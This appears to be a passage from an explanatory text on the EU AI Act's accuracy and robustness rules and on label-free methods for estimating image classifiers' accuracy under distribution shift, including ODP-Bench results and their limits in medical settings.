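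Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act puts a general version of these demands into law. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors from their surroundings. The article sets no numerical threshold, so its force will depend heavily on technical standards and on how authorities interpret "appropriate". The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks.

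These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 15 won't apply directly to a system like Tesla's.

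### Estimating accuracy without labels

Requirements to monitor a system in use are hard to meet because the camera in a car or clinic produces plenty of pictures but no labels. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on such pictures from its outputs alone.

One of them, average thresholded confidence, takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation pictures, say 80%.
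2. Find the confidence that 80% of those pictures exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count how many of the new pictures exceed 0.7. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

Another method uses several models. When the models' accuracy on shifted pictures, plotted against their accuracy on ordinary pictures, falls on a straight line, the share of pictures on which each pair of models agrees often falls on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted pictures.

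Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true performance. This correlation is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if it is no better than guessing. The table gives some of the results.

| Test set | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Best of the ten methods |
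|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Camera-trap animals in new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.796 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 |

The methods work well on the ImageNet sets and badly on the two medical ones. A negative correlation is worse than no information, because a hospital that picked the model with the highest estimate would tend to get a poor one. In the last column, at least one method does fairly well on each set, but it is not always the same one, and a hospital without labels couldn't tell which method to trust.

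Even a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 adds little, because a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy already predicts its ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. The ten methods do not include that simple baseline. Rank correlation also measures only whether the models are in the right order, while a safety decision usually depends on how accurate one model is. If three models have true accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, estimates of 85%, 88% and 91% would give a perfect correlation of 1, even though each estimate is more than 20 points too high.

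Yu and colleagues think that shortcuts explain much of the failure on groups of people. Networks trained on a set of celebrity portraits, for example, learn to associate blond hair with being female. They then confidently classify blond men as not blond, so a method that relies on confidence counts these mistakes as correct. A method that relies on agreement between models has the same problem if the models have all learned the same shortcut. The methods did much better when Yu and colleagues split another dataset into groups by object class, where there was no such shortcut, which supports their explanation. The average correlation over five methods was then between 0.64 and 0.79.

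No method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every shift, because the same pictures could have different labels. If a hospital changes its criteria for calling an X-ray abnormal, for example, the model's accuracy may fall, but every label-free estimate will stay the same because the pictures and the model's outputs have not changed. Any such method therefore has to assume something about how labels relate to pictures after the shift, and checking that assumption requires labels.

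Measuring the error in a new setting takes fairly few labels. If the true error is 13%, labelling 400 randomly chosen pictures from that setting measures it to within about 3 points either way. Another 200 pictures taken in fog would measure model A's 40% error there to within about 7 points. A fall in the estimated accuracy is a good reason to collect such a sample at once, but the sample is still worth collecting when the estimate is steady, because the shifts that these methods miss are often the ones in which the model is confidently wrong.
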